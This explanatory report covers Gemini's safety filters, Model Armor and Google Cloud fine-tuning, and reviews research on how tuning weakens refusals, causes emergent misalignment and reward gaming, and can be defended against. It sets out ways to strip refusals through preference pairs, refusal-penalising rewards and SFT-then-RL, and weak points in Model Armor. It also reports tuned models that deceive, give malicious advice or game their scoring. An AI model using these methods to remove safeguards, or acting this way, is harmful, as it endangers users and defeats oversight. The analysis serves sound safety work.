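Many customers have good reasons to do without the filters. A company that uses Gemini to moderate a forum needs it to read hateful posts and explain which rule they break, but a filter is more likely to block the explanation when the post is worse. Fiction writers have villains who threaten people, and Google gives video game dialogue as a case where a developer might accept more dangerous content. Doctors and lawyers have to describe injuries and assaults accurately. Under the SEVERITY method, a filter could block a medical answer with a high severity score even at BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH, however unlikely the answer was to be harmful. Customers who loosen the filters still have to follow Google's rules on prohibited uses.

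The filters also block harmless text. In one of Google Cloud's code samples, the system instruction tells the model to be as mean as possible, and the user asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. With every threshold at its strictest, the filter blocks the answer as harassment, with a medium probability score of 0.72. Google Cloud defines harassment as abuse of another individual, but the prompt asks only for insults to the universe. The BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH threshold would have let the answer through.

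Lipphardt and colleagues had a similar problem in *Dual Standards*, a 2026 study of content moderation in language models, when they tried to use Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge which of several responses were more heavily moderated. According to a summary by Lantern, Gemini blocked every attempt for safety reasons, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o completed the task. The summary doesn't identify which of Gemini's protections was responsible. The adjustable filters are off by default for this model, so something else blocked the attempts unless the researchers had turned the filters on.

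These cases show that Gemini's protections can block harmless work, but they don't give an error rate for the adjustable filters. Measuring one would require a large set of answers that people had labelled as harmful or harmless. Google Cloud acknowledges that the filters sometimes block harmless content and miss harmful content, but its guides give no figures. Ahmed and Iyer advise customers to build their own harmful and harmless test sets and measure both kinds of error. This is sensible for a bank with a safety team, but a small company that never opened the settings is unlikely to do it.

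That small company is the best argument for a stricter default. If it puts a chatbot on a public website, some visitors will try to jailbreak the model. If it also leaves the default settings unchanged, it gets the setup that Google Cloud recommends only for work without malicious input. A default of BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH would give the company some protection even if it didn't know about the filters, and a novelist or a hospital could still turn them off.

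The main drawback of a stricter default would be more blocked answers for customers who didn't know a filter was on. It would probably do little to prevent the severe harms in the Framework. A customer who wanted help with a weapon could turn the filter off, and the dangerous content category is too crude to reliably stop a visitor who asks careful technical questions. A stricter default would mainly reduce everyday abuse of applications whose owners had given little thought to safety.

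Google could also return the scores by default without blocking anything, as BLOCK_NONE does. The current default returns no scores. With this change, no customer would lose an answer to a false alarm, and a company could see from its own records how often its assistant produced high-scoring text.

### System instructions and Model Armor

Customers who want protection that fits their business can write it into the system instructions. Ahmed and Iyer point out that a customer can define precisely what counts as nudity in its culture, with exceptions, instead of accepting a ready-made category. Customers can also revise instructions that work badly. For example, if "avoid dangerous content" makes the model too cautious, they can replace it with a narrower rule against violent content or talk of illegal drug use.

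System instructions work only as far as the model follows them. Ahmed and Iyer consider them more open to jailbreaks than the filters, and warn that long, complicated instructions can make the model's answers worse. They recommend using both instructions and filters. Fine-tuning is another reason to use both, because it might change how well the model follows instructions and how often it refuses.

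A customer can also make up for the missing biological and cyber categories by having a second Gemini model check each exchange. Google Cloud's *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation* includes a sample instruction for detecting jailbreak attempts, offensive requests and off-topic conversations about subjects such as sports or homework. A customer can add a ban on questions about growing pathogens to this instruction. The checker can make mistakes, because it is also a language model.

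Model Armor, Google Cloud's paid screening service, checks for jailbreaks, prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads), harmful content, sensitive data and malware without relying on the Gemini model to detect them. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the service intercepts prompts before they reach Gemini, which fills a gap left by the platform's adjustable filters.

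A company can apply Model Armor through a template, which is a set of rules attached to particular requests, or through floor settings that protect a whole project. Floor settings are useful in a large company, where a security team can set up screening once instead of relying on every developer to remember it.

Model Armor has two weaknesses that matter in an attack. If it is unavailable or returns an error, Google Cloud lets the request through unscreened so that the customer's application keeps running. Model Armor also doesn't screen documents, so someone could put a harmful request or a hidden instruction in an attached file.

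## How customers fine-tune Gemini

Fine-tuning takes more work than changing a filter setting, because the customer has to collect training data and pay for the training. Customers need no special approval for supervised fine-tuning, the main method. Google Cloud's default quota lets every project run at least one tuning job at a time.

### A tuning job from file to endpoint

To fine-tune Gemini, a customer starts with a file of example conversations. Each record holds one conversation, with labels for the user's messages and the model's replies, and sometimes a system instruction. Google Cloud's *Text tuning* includes a sample in which the model is told to play a pirate dog named Captain Barktholomew and replies in character. An insurer that wants Gemini to sort claims letters would use a letter as the user's message and the correct category as the reply. Because the customer writes both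 sides, it could just as easily write a harmful request and a reply that complies with it.

Google Cloud's *Prepare supervised fine-tuning data for Gemini models* recommends making the examples resemble the requests the finished model will receive, and using thousands of them if necessary. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google Cloud allowed up to 10 million text examples in a file of up to 1 GB, each with up to 131,072 tokens (pieces of text about four characters long).

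The insurer uploads the file to Google's storage service, then picks a base model and a region. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes three training settings. The number of epochs is how many times training goes through the whole file. The adapter size affects how many new weights are trained, and the learning rate multiplier changes how far each step moves them. Google Cloud recommends leaving all three at their defaults for a first job.

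During training, the model predicts the reply in each example token by token, and the adapter is adjusted to make the insurer's reply more likely. The insurer can watch the loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the example replies, and the share of tokens the model predicts correctly. If it also supplies a validation file, it can see the same figures for examples outside the training data. A model that keeps improving on the training file but gets worse on the validation file has probably started to memorise the training examples.

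The service saves checkpoints, the states of the model after successive epochs, and gives each one its own endpoint, an address to which the insurer can send requests. An earlier checkpoint may be better than the last. The insurer uses the same type of request for a tuned model as for the original Gemini. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* puts the price of a tuned Gemini 3 model at 1.5 times that of the base model.

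Many Gemini models can generate reasoning, which Google calls thinking, before they answer. The insurer's examples contain only finished answers, so supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to answer without this step. Google Cloud therefore recommends turning thinking off, or down to its minimum, for the tuned task. This saves money on claims letters, but if a model handles some borderline requests more safely when it reasons first, reducing thinking could weaken that protection. Google Cloud's tuning guide doesn't discuss this possibility.

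### Low-rank adapters

Much of the computation in a language model is multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of weights, called matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in every matrix. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original matrix and learns a correction to add to it.

Suppose that W is a frozen matrix with d rows and k columns. The training creates two thin matrices: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns, where r is a small number called the rank. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the tuned model can use

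W + BA

wherever the original model used W. For an input x, it computes Wx as before and adds BAx.

If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million weights. With a rank of 16, B and A have 80,000 weights each, so training adjusts 160,000 numbers, or 0.64% of the original count. With a rank of 1, it adjusts 10,000. These dimensions are illustrative, and a real model has many such matrices.

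Google Cloud uses the name LoRA for its reinforcement learning method and the more general word "adapter" for supervised fine-tuning. It offered adapter sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and up to 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These sizes are probably ranks.

The rank limits how complicated the correction can be, because the adapter can change a matrix's output in at most r independent directions, but it does not limit how large the correction can be. The correction also applies to every request the tuned model receives, including those unrelated to claims letters. An adapter with 0.64% as many weights is therefore not limited to changing 0.64% of the model's behaviour.

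### What the customer can see, export and delete

The customer can see its own data, the settings, the training curves and the tuned model's answers. It cannot inspect the base model's weights, and Google Cloud documents no way to download the adapter. The "Export last checkpoint only" setting determines only whether the customer gets the intermediate checkpoints as well as the final one. According to Google Cloud, customers have been able to copy a tuned Gemini 3 model to Google's global endpoint since 2 November 2026. The copy still runs on Google's computers.

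Google stores the tuned model and a processed version of the training data in the region where the job ran, though it may do some of the computation elsewhere in the US or EU. Customers can encrypt the stored model and data with their own keys. They can also cancel a running job and delete a tuned model.

A tuned model also depends on its base model staying in service. Google Cloud blocks new access to a model, including for tuning, one month before its retirement date, and nobody can use the model after that date. If an insurer's tuning has damaged a model's safety training, the damaged version should become unusable when Google retires the base model. But the insurer can then tune a newer model on the same file, and may damage its safety training too.

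### Continuous tuning, preference tuning and distillation

Continuous tuning starts from a model that the customer has already tuned. The insurer might use it to train last year's model on this year's letters. According to Google Cloud's *Use continuous tuning for Gemini models*, customers can start from any earlier checkpoint of a model they tuned on or after 11 July 2025. The effects of successive tuning jobs can accumulate, so the results of a safety test run after the first job may no longer hold after the third.

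In preference tuning, each example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a dispreferred one, and training makes the preferred answer more likely and the dispreferred one less likely. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* recommends supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers first, usually for one or two epochs. Preference tuning suits qualities such as tone, where people can say which of two replies they like better but would struggle to write a rule.

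The preference pairs also allow a more direct attack on safety training than supervised fine-tuning, which can only show the model what to do. A customer can mark a refusal as the dispreferred response and train the model away from it. A careful customer could use the same method to train the model away from harmful answers. Google Cloud did not mention preference tuning in its 2026 announcements of tuning for Gemini 3 models, so it may be limited to older models.

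In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The customer supplies only prompts, and the teacher writes the answers. In Google Cloud's *Gemini Distillation Service*, which opened for early access in May 2026, the teacher is Gemini 3.1 Pro and the student is Gemini 2.5 Flash. The student learns from the teacher's raw reasoning as well as its answers. By default, the teacher writes four answers to each prompt. Google recommends at least 1,000 prompts and accepts up to 50,000.

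Distillation gives the customer less control over what the student learns, because the teacher has its own safety training and will presumably refuse some prompts. But it is the only one of these methods meant to transfer a stronger model's abilities, which matters because the Framework ties a new assessment to meaningful new capabilities. The risk is probably small, since a customer who wants the abilities of Gemini 3.1 Pro can pay to use that model directly. Customers also need Google to add them to a list of approved projects, and their access initially lasts 30 days.

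### Reinforcement learning fine-tuning

In June 2026 Google began a preview of reinforcement learning fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies prompts and a reward function that scores answers. The model generates several answers to each prompt, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A sample job in Google Cloud's *Quickstart* generates 16 answers per prompt and goes through the prompts 15 times. A job can take hours or days.

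Scores range from -1 to 1, and a customer can combine up to 16 reward functions with different weights. Google Cloud offers four kinds:

- a comparison of the answer with a reference text;
- a second Gemini model that grades the answer against the customer's instructions;
- Python code that the customer writes and Google runs in an isolated environment;
- a program of the customer's own on Cloud Run, Google's service for hosting software, which receives the answers and returns scores.

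The insurer could use this method to train a model that drafts replies to claimants. A function might check that a draft states the correct payment, and a Gemini grader might score how clearly it explains the decision. The insurer wouldn't have to write any example replies. Google Cloud suggests a few dozen to a few hundred prompts, fewer than it suggests for supervised fine-tuning.

A customer can use a reward to teach answers that it couldn't write or obtain as examples, because it needs only to recognise a good answer, which is often much easier. For instance, a programmer who can't write a very fast sorting routine can still measure how fast one runs. Supervised fine-tuning leaves out the model's reasoning, but training with a reward can also affect that reasoning, because the model reasons before it answers and the reward makes successful lines of reasoning more likely.

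For the same reason, a reward can be riskier than a set of examples. Someone who wanted a model to write working attack code would not need any examples of it, because in principle the reward could come from a program that tests whether an attack succeeded. A customer could also give -1 to every refusal and a higher score to anything else. A similar problem could arise by accident. If the insurer's grader always gives higher scores to complete, confident replies, the training may discourage the model from declining a request or admitting doubt.

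Safety training offers some resistance, because reinforcement learning works on answers that the model already produces at least occasionally. If the model refuses a prompt all 16 times and every refusal scores -1, there is no better answer to reinforce. A customer could get round this with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, a sequence that Google Cloud supports and recommends for combining strict formatting with better reasoning. If the supervised stage made the model refuse less often, reinforcement learning would have more answers to work with.

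In supervised fine-tuning, a reviewer could see what the customer wants by reading the example file. In reinforcement learning, the file might contain ordinary programming questions while the harmful aim is in the scoring program, so checking the file alone would miss it.

### Which models customers can tune

The table gives the dates in Google Cloud's release notes up to 23 November 2026, except for reinforcement learning for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google Cloud listed as supported by August.

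| Model | General release | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 May 2026 | Limited preview 20 May; generally available 19 October | Preview by August |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | Preview 22 June; generally available 19 October | Preview 15 June |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 21 July 2026 | Generally available 19 October | No launch listed |
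| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | Generally available 20 November | No launch listed |

Customers probably can't tune a Gemini 3 Pro model or any Gemini 4 model yet. The release notes have no entry for tuning these models, and the detailed feature lists in the launch announcements for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon don't include tuning. Gemini 3.1 Pro can, however, act as a teacher in distillation.

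Customers could tune an earlier Pro model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google Cloud listed its tuning limits, and in the forum post *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer describes using tuned versions of it in a live service. Google Cloud later set 16 October 2026 as the retirement date for the main Gemini 2.5 models, but some may have stayed in use. *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, by another customer, describes a notice from Google that Gemini 2.5 Flash would enter "Extended Lifecycle Access" that month.

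Google's release notes and tuning guides do not give safety as a reason for these limits. The limits seem only partly consistent with caution. Customers can tune the cheaper Flash models but not the most capable models, and Google has placed none of the tunable Flash models it assessed at a CCL. Gemini 3.8 Flash fits this pattern less well, because Google cleared it using the results for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had reached the CBRN and cyber alert thresholds. If Google were keeping tuning away from models close to a CCL, Gemini 3.8 Flash would be an obvious model to exclude.

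Ordinary product schedules explain the list at least as well. All four models in the table got tuning after their general release, about 11 weeks later for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 13 weeks later for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini 4 Argon, the first of the new series, became generally available only on 13 October, so a similar delay would put tuning in January 2027. Gemini 3.1 Pro was still in preview in November. The notes don't list a tuning launch for Gemini 3.7 Flash either, but Google replaced that model with Gemini 3.8 Flash after less than three weeks.

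### Safety checks that Google documents

Google Cloud's guides to preparing data and running tuning jobs do not mention screening the examples for harmful content, though they describe other requirements. The distillation service, for instance, checks the format of the prompts and stops a job if more than 10% of them are longer than 8,000 tokens. Google may screen for harmful material without saying so, perhaps to avoid helping people evade the screening. But customers have no published rule to follow, and outsiders can't judge how well any such screening works.

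The guides don't describe a safety check on the finished model either. When a reinforcement learning job succeeds, Google Cloud deploys the tuned model to an endpoint in the customer's project, and the guides mention no review before that. In supervised fine-tuning, customers can add an automatic evaluation, a feature still in preview. In Google's example, a model grades the fluency of the answers, and other options measure how closely the answers match reference texts. A customer could write its own test of whether the tuned model still refuses dangerous requests, but Google Cloud does not suggest one.

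The standard training curves would be unlikely to reveal a loss of safety, because they show how well the model predicts the customer's examples. An insurer would see good results if the model sorted letters correctly, however it had learned to handle other requests. If the examples were harmful, better scores would mean the model was learning to produce more harmful answers.

Google Cloud doesn't specify in these guides whether the content filters apply to tuned models. They probably do, because they are separate from the model and a tuned model accepts the same type of request as the original. The adjustable filters would then presumably be off by default for tuned models too. The built-in protections that Google's Firebase guide describes for all Gemini models should also extend to tuned ones, but a customer that depended on them would want Google to confirm this.

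Google's advice to customers is mostly about quality, and recommends accurate labels, a validation file and examples that resemble real requests. For the insurer's letter sorter, following this advice would normally produce a file with no dangerous requests, and so no refusals. Real requests to a public chatbot include attempts at abuse, so the same advice would be a reason to include them in the file, along with suitable refusals. Google Cloud does not say this in its guide to preparing data.

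An insurer could do a basic check with the tools it already has by sending the same dangerous requests to the original model and the tuned one and counting the refusals. If the tuned model refused less often, the insurer could repeat the test on earlier checkpoints to find when the change began.

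## What fine-tuning does to a model's safety training

Fine-tuning can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, even when the training data is harmless. It can also change how the model behaves on subjects unrelated to the training data, and it might teach the model a dangerous skill. An insurer that counted refusals before and after tuning would notice the first change but could miss the other two. The Framework treats refusals as a mitigation, while a new skill could bring a model closer to a CCL.

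### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether customers could damage a model's safety training by accident. They tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's tuning service, and Meta's open model Llama 2. The training data came from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then sent the models 330 harmful requests that OpenAI's or Meta's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5.

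Before tuning, about 5% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers got the worst safety rating. After one pass through the training data, the figure was 31.8% with Alpaca and 23.9% with Dolly. For Llama 2, it rose from less than 1% to 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly. Safety fell most on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. A higher learning rate and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, but more passes through the data did not necessarily.

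Researchers have since found the same effect in newer models, though its size varies widely. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for four small open models on harmless data, with one pass through each dataset. Averaged across seven sets of harmful requests, the tuned model refused less often than the original in 15 of 16 cases. The table shows the change in refusal rate, in percentage points, for each kind of training data.

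| Model | Refusal rate before tuning | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | Not tested | Not tested |

Training on code barely affected Qwen3 4B but left Llama 3.2 3B refusing only 13.6% of harmful requests, so a company can't judge the risk from the subject of its data alone. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B after ordinary adapter training on school maths problems, even though maths looks safe in this table. Gemma is Google's family of open models, so the Gemma result is about as close to Gemini as experiments on open models get.

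Seth and colleagues also describe two cases that resemble what a business might do. In one, they trained a model to assess credit risk using 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts designed to make it break fair-lending rules, the tuned model refused none, and 96% of its answers used characteristics such as sex or religion to justify decisions. The original model refused 8.3% of these prompts and gave such justifications in 67% of its answers. Tuning made an existing weakness worse, and a general safety test would hardly have shown the change.

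The other case was a clinical assistant trained on 8,000 doctor-patient consultations. It kept nearly all of its medical knowledge, but its refusal rate on one standard test fell from 87% to 57.5%, and it began answering questions such as how to make illegal drugs.

Medical models from other developers show a similar but less uniform pattern. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, two medically tuned models scored worse than the Qwen3 models they came from, with the score falling from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), medical tuning made one family of models safer and three less safe, while the effect on Google's MedGemma depended on the model's size. The family that improved suggests that developers can specialise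 a model without making it less safe, though they probably have to plan for this.

Qi and colleagues suggested two explanations for the damage. A model might forget its safety training as it learns new material, or training it to be helpful might conflict with training it to be harmless. The experiments in *DataShield* (2026) support the second explanation. Tuned models could still recognise harmful requests but had become more inclined to comply with requests in general.

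Fine-tuning also seems to weaken safety more when the training answers are unfamiliar to the model. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions. The model lost far less of its safety when the answers were its own than when people had written them. An insurer's category labels are harmless but unlike a chatbot's usual replies, so they may count as unfamiliar too.

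Measurements of a tuned model's safety are unstable. Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. In the most extreme case, one run produced a model that fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests and another produced one that fulfilled 82%. One of Seth and colleagues' medically tuned models refused 79.5% of the requests in one test and 22.1% in another. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) shows that the verdict on a tuned model can also depend on which evaluator scores its answers. It is well established that fine-tuning tends to weaken safety in open models, but a single before-and-after comparison is weak evidence of how much safety a particular model has lost.

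All of this damage was accidental. Qi and colleagues also showed that customers can deliberately remove a model's safeguards through a commercial tuning service.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, which they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o and several open models on about 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws without warning the user. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reproduces one example, in which a user wants help with a script that fetches alerts from a web address. The code in the reply checks whether the address is permitted, but the check lets some lookalike addresses through.

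When asked about unrelated subjects, the tuned GPT-4o sometimes gave malicious advice, behaved deceptively or expressed a wish to harm people. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate depended heavily on the questions. It was about 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked because they produced interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance.

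Models that Betley's team trained on secure code did not become misaligned. Neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for an innocent reason, such as teaching. The flawed code was therefore not enough by itself to cause misalignment, and the apparent deception of the user seems to have mattered.

Emergent misalignment also differs from a loss of refusals. In a talk on *Emergent Misalignment*, one of the researchers said that the model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests. A customer who tested only for refusals could mistake such a model for a safe one.

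Schreiber and Goldstein tested how common emergent misalignment is. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on the insecure code, then trained the open models again on secure code. They counted an open model as misaligned only if its insecure version did significantly worse than its secure version, which separates emergent misalignment from the general damage that any tuning can do. GPT-4o showed the effect again, most strongly on questions about deception. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both runs. Three others showed it in one.

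Other training data has produced this problem in much smaller models. Turner, Soligo and colleagues found it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, using new sets of narrowly harmful examples. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Chua and colleagues in which bad medical data affected about 42% of one 32-billion-parameter model's answers, while insecure code had no effect on it.

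Bad advice may be closer to general bad behaviour than a subtle coding flaw is. It is also the more worrying training data for businesses. An insurer that trains a model on accurate category labels is in much the same position as the researchers who trained on secure code, but a broker that trains a chatbot on years of its own sales calls, some of which misled customers, might have a real problem.

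The finding could matter for reinforcement learning too. Schreiber and Goldstein describe work by Taylor and colleagues in which models became broadly misaligned after learning to game their scoring, even though the tasks had no harmful content. A Google Cloud customer's carelessly written reward function might encourage similar gaming.

Researchers disagree about why the effects of such narrow training spread so far. One explanation is that the model already contains something like a villainous character, learned from its original training text, and that fine-tuning brings this character out. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides the strongest evidence. It identified a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that seemed to carry the character. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers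 from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the character's directions to an untuned model made it misaligned as well.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict how misaligned a model's answer to a question would be after fine-tuning by looking at its internal activity on that question beforehand. This is a related sign that the tendency towards misalignment exists before fine-tuning. Soligo (2025) points to similar work at OpenAI and Anthropic on internal features that correspond to personas.

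Another explanation is that training favours the rule that is easiest to learn. A model could fit the training examples by learning "write insecure code when asked for code" or the broader rule "behave badly". According to research summarised in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the broader rule fits the data with less error and is more stable, so training tends to settle on it. This is compatible with the idea that the model takes on an existing character, because a character it already has would be easy to adopt.

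*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead treats the effect as erosion, in which tuning wears away the safety training and exposes older behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, since models that started out better aligned lost more, but they acknowledge that those models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Erosion also doesn't easily explain why the tuned GPT-4o kept refusing requests, unless tuning can wear away a model's good behaviour without wearing away its refusals.

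Some of the disagreement may come from the tests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that measured rates for the same answers change substantially with the judge or threshold used, and that the usual tests do not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Its benchmark covers eight kinds of misbehaviour, compares each harmful dataset with a harmless counterpart, and reports refusals separately. Comparing figures from different studies, such as 6%, 27.7% and 40.7%, is therefore a poor way to judge which training data is worse.

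### Dangerous capabilities

A model that answers every request can do serious harm only if its answers are good enough. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, a pair of open models, in August 2025. Anyone can retrain an open model without supervision, so before the release OpenAI tested whether a determined attacker could make the models' answers that good through fine-tuning.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They used reinforcement learning, with web browsing for biology and security competition exercises for cyber attacks. The tuned model still did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model below OpenAI's High capability level in both fields. It may have added slightly to what other open models could already do in biology. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b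 & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and agreed that the larger model had not reached the High level.

This is reassuring about gpt-oss as it was in 2025, but less so about tuning in general, because the outcome depends on how capable the model is before tuning and how far it is from the threshold. A customer who tuned Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose predecessor had already passed Google's alert thresholds for CBRN and cyber, would probably start closer to the threshold than OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss.

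Google Cloud customers also have less to work with than OpenAI's team, which had full access to the weights, its own training systems and experts who knew the model well. A customer can only train an adapter and change a few settings. These limits make a large gain in capability less likely, but only a test could show how much less. Such a test could follow OpenAI's study by tuning the model as hard as the service allows and then repeating the capability assessment.

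Fine-tuning can also restore abilities that a developer has tried to remove. Some developers filter dangerous material out of the original training data or try to remove the knowledge from a finished model. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Google, warns that fine-tuning can get round both methods by adding the missing knowledge. A small dataset may be enough to restore knowledge that was supposedly removed from a model.

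### How far the results apply to Gemini

Few of these experiments involved Gemini, and those that did used Gemini 1.5, which Google has long since replaced. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100 misleading answers to trivia questions. They then gave it provocative prompts and used a classifier to score its answers for toxicity from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.20 to 0.32, compared with 0.18 to 0.26 for GPT-4o. The researchers kept only the most toxic of ten answers to each prompt, so these scores are higher than a typical answer's would be. Even so, training on a small set of false trivia answers made Gemini more offensive on subjects such as religion and gender, which looks a lot like emergent misalignment.

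*FineTuneBench* (2024), an earlier study, gives the opposite impression. The researchers tried to teach Gemini 1.5 models recent news through Google's tuning service, but after 30 epochs the models could answer at most 5% of the questions they had trained on. When asked about fictional people from the training data, they mostly still replied that no such person was known. The researchers suspected that Google's tuning method was too weak to overcome the model's original training.

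If so, the same weakness might have kept tuning from removing Gemini's refusals of harmful requests. But the trivia experiment used the same generation of models and changed their behaviour with far fewer examples. Tuning may have been better at changing how Gemini behaves than at teaching it new facts, which would make it harder for customers to add dangerous knowledge but easier to undo safety training. Google may also have changed its tuning method since then.

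No comparable results seem to be public for the Gemini 3 models that customers can tune now, so any estimate has to be based on other models. Using adapters is no reason to expect less damage, because Seth and colleagues used them throughout, and Turner and colleagues caused emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible.

Keeping the weights private does not prevent the effect either. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, where the only setting they could control was the number of epochs, and the model still lost much of its safety.

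The way a company runs its tuning service can make a difference. In 2025 Fraser and colleagues used OpenAI's service to tune GPT-4o mini on the same kinds of harmless data that had made all their open models more harmful. GPT-4o mini became less harmful. The researchers found a mention of a safety evaluation in the training log, and concluded that OpenAI had probably added protections during training or when the model answered. During the tests, OpenAI also warned them that their account had broken its rules on political campaigning, almost certainly because of the test questions.

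GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 and GPT-4o mini in 2025 are thus two precedents for a closed model, with opposite results. No published evidence shows that Gemini resembles GPT-4o mini. Unless Google has protections it doesn't describe, ordinary tuning probably weakens the refusals of current Gemini models, but results for other models vary too much to say by how much.

### Defences for a tuning service

*Frontier Mitigations* sorts protections against severe harm into five types:

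- limits on capability, such as removing dangerous material from the training data;
- safety training;
- detection and intervention, such as classifiers that block harmful answers;
- access control, such as verifying who a user is;
- help for outsiders who defend against AI-enabled threats.

Fine-tuning can undo safety training and limits on a model's capabilities, but it leaves classifiers and access controls in place. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that companies offering fine-tuning screen customers, check their datasets for harmful patterns, and compare the model's safety before and after fine-tuning. Its members do not commit to using these measures. Researchers have tested several such defences, along with changes to the training itself.

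The simplest defence is to add harmful requests, paired with suitable refusals, to the training file. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites research by Bianchi and colleagues in which adding about 5% of such examples was often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. For an insurer with 500 claims letters, that would mean adding about 25 refusals.

Qi and colleagues had less success with a model that already had safety training. Adding 500 safety examples to the Alpaca dataset reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers after tuning from 31.8% to 19.7%. Using 1,000 examples did not help further, as the rate was 22.1%. Both rates were well above the 5.5% measured before tuning. A few hundred sample refusals are a weak substitute for the original safety training, which used reinforcement learning from human judgements. An operator such as Google could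 automatically add safety examples to every customer's tuning job, which would protect customers unaware of the problem. However, too many refusals in the data could make the model refuse harmless requests.

**Constraining the training.** Other methods stop training from changing the parts of the model that matter most for safety. Seth and colleagues tested one called SafeGrad, which removes the part of each training step that conflicts with safety. Llama 3.1 8B refused 80.3% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 51.9% after ordinary training on legal data, and 93.6% after training with SafeGrad. The SafeGrad version also scored about 10 percentage points higher on a law exam than the ordinarily trained one. Its refusal rate was higher than the original model's, which could mean that it had become safer or that it now refused too much.

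Many rival methods barely improved on ordinary training when Seth and colleagues tried them on different models. Some that do work make the model worse at its task. The method proposed in *RefusalGuard* protected refusals well, but in a test with harmful training data, a Qwen model scored 63.5% on maths problems with the method and 72.5% without it. Companies may be reluctant to pay for tuning that makes the model worse at the job they are tuning it for.

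Only Google could build these methods into its service, but a customer can train less. Schreiber and Goldstein saved their open models at intervals during training and found that the models gained most of their coding skill before becoming misaligned. In five of the seven cases of misalignment, stopping earlier would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of the skill. They could not save GPT-4o at intervals, so they cut its learning rate to 3% of the original, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment with little loss of task performance.

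Google Cloud customers can lower the learning rate too, but stopping early would be harder because Google saves a checkpoint only after each full pass through the data. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, the misalignment appeared during the first pass, in one case about a fifth of the way through, so the first checkpoint could come too late.

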